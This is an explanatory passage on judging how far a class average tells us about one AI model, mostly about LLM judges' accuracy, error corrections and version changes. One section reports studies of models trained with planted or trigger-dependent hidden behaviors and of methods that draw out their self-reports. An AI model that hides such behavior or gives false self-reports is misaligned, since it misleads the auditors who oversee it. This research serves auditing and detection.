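In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested models' predictions about their own answers to specific prompts, such as whether an edit would change the answer. If edits change only 5 percent of answers, a model can be right 95 percent of the time by always predicting no change. The researchers therefore subtracted from each model's score the score of a simple rule that uses only how often the model's answers change overall.

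Current models beat such rules on some tasks but made basic mistakes. GPT-5.5 predicted that adding a short misleading statement to a math problem wouldn't change its answer, but the addition changed it from 623 to 622 in nine of ten trials. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92 percent chance that its code would use certain built-in functions, because programmers normally solve the problem that way, but it used them in one of five attempts.

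Rewarding models for correct self-predictions during training raised overall scores in three model families, with some improvement on tasks not used in training. Zeng and colleagues don't attribute the gains to privileged access, since a model could also improve by learning more about how language models respond to edits.

### Reports of planted behaviors

The clearest cases of models reporting something specific to themselves involve behaviors that researchers planted. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a model that was trained on insecure code and could then state that its code was insecure, although nobody had trained it to say so. General knowledge about AI assistants wouldn't include this fact.

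Models are much less likely to report a behavior that appears only in response to a rare trigger. In *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) developed a way to draw out such reports. They compare a model's internal activity on the data that taught it the behavior with its activity on ordinary prompts. They then train a small add-on that keeps this difference present in the model's activity while it answers general questions about itself.

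With this add-on, all seven tested versions of a 14-billion-parameter model reported their hidden behavior, though not in every answer. An earlier method, Introspection Adapters, trains one add-on on many models with known behaviors and applies it to new ones. Its success rate ranged from zero to 100 percent, depending on the behavior. Where it failed, more than 95 percent of its answers described behaviors that the model didn't have. The new method roughly halved the rate of these false reports.

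These results fit the finding that ordinary self-reports are generic. Kutsyk and Zieliński also start by observing that a model asked about itself tends to make standard claims about being helpful and harmless. Their method requires access to the model's internals and the data that taught it the behavior, which most users don't have. It also trains the model to continue answers that begin by agreeing that something about it is unusual, which could encourage it to invent an unusual trait. The researchers could identify false reports because they knew which behavior each model had learned. An auditor who doesn't know this would have to test whether the model behaves as it says.

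## When a class average says something about one member

Self-reports seldom show how one model differs from others, so people often estimate an untested judge's accuracy from the average for similar judges. But a judge resembles different groups of judges in different ways, and those groups can have very different averages.

### One judge, several classes

Suppose a company wants a small model from vendor A to grade summaries as good or bad, and nobody has checked this model's verdicts. Published tests cover many other judges, whose average accuracy is 80 percent. Vendor A's judges average 85 percent, small judges 72 percent, and judges of summaries 68 percent. The model belongs to all four classes, and all four averages can be correct.

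Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that it affects the other main interpretations of probability as well as the one that defines a probability as a frequency within some class. His response is to treat conditional probabilities as basic. The same verdict can have an 85 percent chance of being right given that it comes from a vendor A model and a 72 percent chance given that it comes from a small model, and there need not be a single unconditional figure.

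The company still has to choose one of them to act on. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) also identifies the difficulty as working out which facts should constrain a person's degree of belief about an individual case.

A common rule is to use the narrowest class with enough data. The narrowest class here is small vendor A models that grade summaries, and the unchecked model may be the only one. The company could instead start from 80 percent, add 5 points for the vendor, and subtract 8 for the size and 12 for the task, which gives 65 percent. This works only if the effects are additive. If vendor A's other judges are mostly large, the 5 points partly reflect their size and don't fully apply to a small model.

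Narrow classes also need a lot of data. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, tested this in a simulation of a judge that grades AI agents. They sorted the agents' runs into 48 groups by length, kind of task and amount of tool use, and required at least five checked successes and five checked failures in a group before estimating the judge's error rates there. With 600 checked runs, the qualifying groups covered only 20.9 percent of the runs to be evaluated, compared with 80.5 percent when 4,800 runs were checked.

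### Exchangeability in use

A class average is a reasonable estimate of a new judge's accuracy if the judge is exchangeable with the measured ones, meaning that the analyst knows nothing in advance that sets it apart. If the measured AI judges average 80 percent, an analyst who knows only that a new model is an AI judge can reasonably expect 80 percent from it, but has reason to expect less after learning that the model is small.

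How people choose judges can also break exchangeability. Suppose ten judges are all 80 percent accurate, and a developer tests each on 50 items and keeps the one with the highest score. That score will average about 88 percent because of luck. If a class contains only judges chosen this way, its average score will be inflated, and a judge that wasn't chosen this way will tend to score below it.

With reference answers, an analyst can test some forms of exchangeability. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) tested whether a judge makes the same mistakes whichever AI agent it is grading. Three AI judges read code patches that 35 agents had written for 250 software issues and decided whether each patch resolved its issue. The software's tests supplied the reference answers. Li then shuffled each judge's verdicts among patches for the same issue with the same test result. If the agent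 made no difference, the shuffled verdicts would resemble the real ones. For all three judges, acceptance rates varied more between agents in the real data than in any of 9,999 shuffles.

Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 65.7 percent of the median agent's failed patches, but the figure ranged from 7.5 to 95.0 percent across agents. The extremes are less certain because some agents had few failures. Failed patches from agents that resolved more issues were accepted more often than other agents' failed patches on the same issues, with an average rank correlation of 0.82. A follow-up with eight agents built on different software found the same association. A judge's error rate on weak agents is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on strong ones.

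### The average and its members

Even when exchangeability holds, a precise average can leave a wide range of possibilities for one judge. Suppose someone has measured ten judges, and their accuracies have a mean of 80 percent and a standard deviation of 8 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the class average is

mean ± *t* × *s*/√*k*,

where *s* is the standard deviation, *k* is the number of judges and *t* is a multiplier that allows for the small sample, 2.26 for ten judges. This gives about 74 to 86 percent. A prediction interval for one new judge must also include the spread between judges:

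mean ± *t* × *s* × √(1 + 1/*k*).

This gives about 61 to 99 percent. Measuring more judges makes the average more precise but leaves the spread in place:

| Judges measured | Interval for the class average | Interval for one new judge |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74–86% | 61–99% |
| 100 | 78–82% | 64–96% |
| 1,000 | 79.5–80.5% | 64–96% |

Both formulas assume that the judges' accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, which is a poor fit near 100 percent.

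The 8-point spread may also include measurement error. A random-effects model separates the two by treating each measured accuracy as

μ + *u*ᵢ + *e*ᵢ,

where μ is the class average, *u*ᵢ is judge *i*'s true difference from it and *e*ᵢ is sampling error. If someone checked 50 verdicts from each judge, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of about 5.7 points. Variances add, so subtracting 5.7² from 8² leaves a true spread that is also about 5.7 points. The prediction interval for a new judge's true accuracy narrows to about 66 to 94 percent. The wider interval, 61 to 99 percent, then describes the score that a new judge might get on another 50 items.

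The model also changes how much each judge counts toward the average. If one judge has 50 checked verdicts and another has 5,000, pooling all the verdicts gives the second judge 100 times as much weight as the first. With a true spread of 5.7 points, random-effects pooling gives the second judge only about twice as much weight, because we learn almost nothing about the other judges from thousands of extra checks on one.

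### Counting related models by family

These intervals also assume that the ten judges' accuracies are independent. Models from one developer share training data and methods, so their accuracies may be similar. In an extreme case, five developers each supply two judges, and each developer's two judges are equally accurate. The analyst then has only five independent measurements, and the interval for the class average widens from 74–86 percent to about 69–91 percent.

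Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, faced this problem with 25 judges from eight vendors, including seven from one vendor. They measured stability, not accuracy. Their main figure is how much less often a judge repeats its verdict when the instructions are reworded than when it gets the same prompt again. They tested whether the average drop exceeded 2 percentage points, the smallest they considered important, using standard errors that treat vendors as the independent units. Some judges were too inconsistent on identical prompts for this comparison, so the numbers of judges and vendors vary by task.

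| Task | Judges | Vendors | Average loss, in points | Standard error | Clearly above 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence | 19 | 6 | 18.1 | 2.6 | Yes |
| Checking facts | 24 | 8 | 5.7 | 1.2 | Yes |
| Choosing the preferred answer | 20 | 7 | 4.5 | 1.2 | No |
| Choosing the more relevant passage | 24 | 8 | 3.4 | 1.0 | No |

Treating every judge as independent would have shrunk the standard errors by a factor of 1.37 to 1.63, and all four tasks would have passed. Bellibatlu and colleagues set the 2-point threshold after seeing the first judge's results, so it deserves some caution.

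Relying on one family can also hide how much judges differ. An earlier version of the study used three judges from a single vendor and concluded that stability depended more on the task than on the judge. On three tasks, the gaps between the most and least stable judges were only 1.4, 4.4 and 12.2 points, while each judge's results varied by 12.4 to 16.2 points across tasks. With 25 judges, the gaps ranged from 12.2 to 27.0 points, and Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew the claim. A prediction interval based on the original three judges would have been far too narrow for a judge from another vendor.

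Measurements of a vendor's other models can help when estimating a new judge from that vendor. A random-effects model can include a vendor term that pulls the new judge's estimate toward those of the vendor's other models. But similar judges don't always share a vendor, since the judges in Kohli's most correlated pairs came from different companies.

### Borrowing a judge's error rates

Borrowed figures often enter an evaluation through the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Hanada and Futami's correction for annotators' mistakes has the same form. For a judge's pass rate, it is

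share correct = (pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge passes 70 percent of a model's answers. Nobody has checked this judge, so the developer borrows the class averages, a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. The correction gives (0.7 + 0.8 − 1)/0.7, or 71 percent. If the judge's own specificity differs from the average, the right answer changes:

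| This judge's specificity | Share of answers that are correct |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% |
| 0.80, as borrowed | 71% |
| 0.95 | 76% |

At a specificity of 0.6, the judge passes 40 percent of wrong answers, so more of its passes are mistakes. The pass rate is 70 percent in every row, so it does not show which row applies.

Ameur and colleagues give an exact formula for the error. If θ is the true share of correct answers, *s*₀ and *t*₀ are the borrowed sensitivity and specificity, and *s* and *t* are the judge's actual rates on these answers, the corrected estimate is too high by

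[θ(*s* − *s*₀) + (1 − θ)(*t*₀ − *t*)] / (*s*₀ + *t*₀ − 1).

In the 60 percent row, this is 0.4 × 0.2/0.7, or 11 points. A larger sample of answers doesn't reduce it.

A small denominator magnifies errors here, as it does with annotators' labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable as the denominator approaches zero.

Lee and colleagues recommend the correction for AI judges partly because it still works when the checked answers and the new ones contain different shares of correct answers. This holds only if sensitivity and specificity stay the same. They also provide a confidence interval that accounts for the error from estimating those two rates from a sample. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers checked, and a very large unchecked set, the estimate of 71 percent has a margin of about 7 points either way. That margin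 covers sampling error in the judge's own rates, but not the difference between this judge and the judges who supplied the borrowed rates.

Borrowed error rates can fail even when the judge stays the same and only the evaluated model changes. Li corrected the pass rate of each new agent version with error rates measured on its predecessor. Over 20 pairs of versions, the average error in the estimated difference between old and new rose from 3.8 points without correction to 19.5 points with it. Much of this increase occurs because the correction divides by the difference between the judge's acceptance rates for successful and failed patches, which is small. At its median rates, Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted 90.4 percent of successful patches and 65.7 percent of failed ones. Dividing by that difference, about 0.25, multiplies the effect of any change in the judge's error rates by four.

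Noise in the estimated error rates could also make a corrected figure worse. On a separate set of web agents, correction raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. To test whether noise alone could explain this, Li simulated judges whose error rates didn't depend on the agent. None of the simulations showed as large a relative increase, so differences in the judges' error rates from agent to agent were at least partly responsible.

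Such differences arise partly because agents produce different kinds of work. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis in which three judges of web tasks recognized 84 to 88 percent of successes among the shortest third of runs, but only 18 to 48 percent among the longest. Length may not be the cause, but an average over all runs would mislead anyone evaluating an agent that takes many steps.

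In a partly simulated benchmark with four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that correcting with average rates produced errors of up to 24.5 points. Its 95 percent intervals contained the true success rate 1.6 percent of the time, and it never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 attempts. Having people check a random sample of runs kept the largest average error below 0.3 points, and the intervals contained the true rate about 94 percent of the time. This second method uses the judge's verdicts to reduce noise, but its validity comes from the random checks.

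The correction is better justified when the rates come from the same judge doing the same job. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a scientific paper, with a measured sensitivity of 87.1 percent and specificity of 96.8 percent. At those rates, the correction leaves a raw figure of 20 percent at about 20 and lowers one of 6 percent to about 3. The paper's main conclusions were the same with and without the correction.

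A correction cannot recover a signal that the judge never gives. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a deployed judge that caught about a fifth of the known defect patterns in conversations with an AI agent. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing although people confirmed 23 defects, so the formula gives a defect rate of zero or less. Even for batches with some flags, the corrected rate was only a rough illustration, because the judge's sensitivity was measured for whole defect patterns and the formula needs the sensitivity for single conversation turns.

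### Error budgets, majority votes and single judges

A class's average accuracy may be exactly right for planning even when it is nearly useless for estimating one judge's accuracy. Suppose a class of judges has an average accuracy of 80 percent and a spread of 8 points, and a company needs verdicts on 10,000 answers.

| Who grades the answers | Expected wrong verdicts | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
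| A newly drawn random judge for each answer | 2,000 | 40 |
| Ten random judges, 1,000 answers each | 2,000 | about 260 |
| One random judge for all of them | 2,000 | about 800 |

A company that spreads the work widely can plan for 2,000 errors without knowing anything about individual judges. If it draws one judge to do all of it, 1,000 or 3,000 errors would be unsurprising. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* similarly argues that statistical tools can reduce the reference class problem over many predictions but can't solve it for an individual case. The calculation requires random draws. If half the work goes to one vendor, that vendor's average should get half the weight.

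Average accuracy can also predict the result of a vote. Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority of equally accurate voters becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows, if each is right more than half the time. Owen, Grofman and Feld (1989), in *Proving a Distribution-Free Generalization of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, proved that the voters don't have to be equally accurate. The average is enough, under these conditions:

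- There are two possible answers, one of them right, and either is equally likely in advance.
- The voters' choices are independent.
- A simple majority decides.
- The voters' average probability of being right is a fixed number above 50 percent.

If voters err independently and their average accuracy is above 50 percent, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100 percent as the number of voters grows. If the average is below 50 percent, that chance approaches zero. At exactly 50 percent, it can settle anywhere from 39 to 61 percent, depending on how accuracy is distributed among the voters. Berend and Paroush (1998), in *When is Condorcet's Jury Theorem valid?*, found necessary and sufficient conditions for the theorem to hold when voters differ in accuracy, but they also assume independence.

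The theorem describes large groups, and small ones can behave differently. Owen and colleagues give the example of three voters with accuracies of 100, 28 and 28 percent. Their average accuracy is 52 percent, but the majority is right only 48 percent of the time, because it is wrong whenever both weak voters are wrong (0.72 × 0.72 ≈ 0.52).

Kanazawa (1998), in *A brief note on a further refinement of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, describes a result by Boland that rules out such cases. With *n* voters, the majority is at least as accurate as the average voter if the average is at least

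1/2 + 1/(2*n*).

The threshold for average accuracy is 67 percent for three voters, 56 percent for nine and 50.5 percent for 101. Kanazawa adds that, above this threshold, a group whose members differ in accuracy does at least as well as a uniform group with the same average. Nine independent judges with an average accuracy of 80 percent would therefore reach a correct majority at least 98 percent of the time, however their accuracies differed.

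Real judges rarely meet these conditions. An average over items can hide hard items on which most judges are wrong. Suppose every judge has a 95 percent chance of being right on three quarters of the items and a 35 percent chance on the rest. Each judge is 80 percent accurate overall. A very large panel deciding by majority vote would get nearly all of the easier items right and nearly all of the hard ones wrong, so it would be about 75 percent accurate, which is worse than a single judge. The judges' average chance of being right has to exceed 50 percent on each item that the vote is supposed to settle.

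Treating votes as independent also gives bad predictions for AI judges. Yang and colleagues formed juries by asking the same judge several times. Predictions that used the judge's accuracy and assumed independent errors differed from the jury's actual accuracy by a median of 7.8 points on one dataset and 9.3 on another. Allowing for the correlation between errors cut the median gap to 0.8 and 0.4 points.

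The class average is weak evidence for a decision about one judge. In the example with ten measured judges, a new judge has about a 13 percent chance of being less than 70 percent accurate. As in the earlier shrinkage example, a class average with this spread gives only as much information as about 24 checks of the judge's own verdicts, so a larger sample of checks is better evidence.

### When the task or the version changes

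A model's accuracy as a judge varies with the task, so all judgments by one model don't form a class with a single accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B was 67.8 percent accurate on LLMBar (a set of deliberately tricky comparisons), 76.9 percent on PandaLM and 68.8 percent on comparisons from Chatbot Arena. On technical answers with three possible grades, it matched the reference grade 53.0 percent of the time.

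All 25 of Bellibatlu and colleagues' judges reached 70 percent accuracy at choosing the more relevant passage, but only six reached 40 percent at rating the coherence of summaries. A judge that always gave the most common coherence rating would have scored 34.8 percent. Coherence had five possible ratings and relevance had two choices, so the percentages aren't directly comparable, which is a reason not to average them into one figure for a judge.

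The software around a judge can also affect how consistent its ratings are. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 both through a direct connection and inside an agent program that sent items in batches. When rating coherence, the model repeated its own rating of an identical prompt 99.8 percent of the time through the direct connection and 68.4 percent of the time inside the program. They made this comparison on only one model, but the figure from the direct connection would have greatly overstated that model's consistency inside the program.

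Replacing a judge with a newer version can change its verdicts in ways that an average does not show. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had the old and new versions of three models score the same research proposals.

| | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | No clear change | 39% |
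| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | More lenient | 59% |

The new Mistral judge gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different explanation for each proposal and could list defects, but its scores no longer separated good proposals from bad ones well. The other two upgrades improved that separation on a set of proposals chosen to test it. The new Mistral judge could still tell good work from bad on 48 code reviews, so the failure was specific to this model, task and prompt. Rewording the prompt partly restored the differences between scores.

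Zhang and Yang propose testing a new version of a judge with about 200 calls on a fixed set of items before relying on it. If its scores have only moved up or down together, the user can recalibrate them. If the order of the items has changed, the user has to score the old items again. If most scores have collapsed to one value, the user shouldn't deploy the judge in that setup. The test gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of models, though Zhang and Yang had set its thresholds after seeing some of their data.

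Upgrades don't reliably improve accuracy either. Only two of Yang and colleagues' 18 comparisons between neighboring models in a series showed a statistically reliable gain.

### Conditions for quoting a class average

A class average is reasonable evidence about one member when:

- The person quoting it names the class, including the task, the model versions and how someone chose the members to measure.
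- Nothing known about this member, including the reason for choosing it, suggests that it differs from the measured ones.
- A prediction interval accompanies the average, and the calculation counts related models by family.
- The measured members worked with similar items, instructions and software. For borrowed error rates, they also graded work from similar models.
- The decision can tolerate any accuracy within the prediction interval. Otherwise, someone has to check a random sample of this member's own verdicts.
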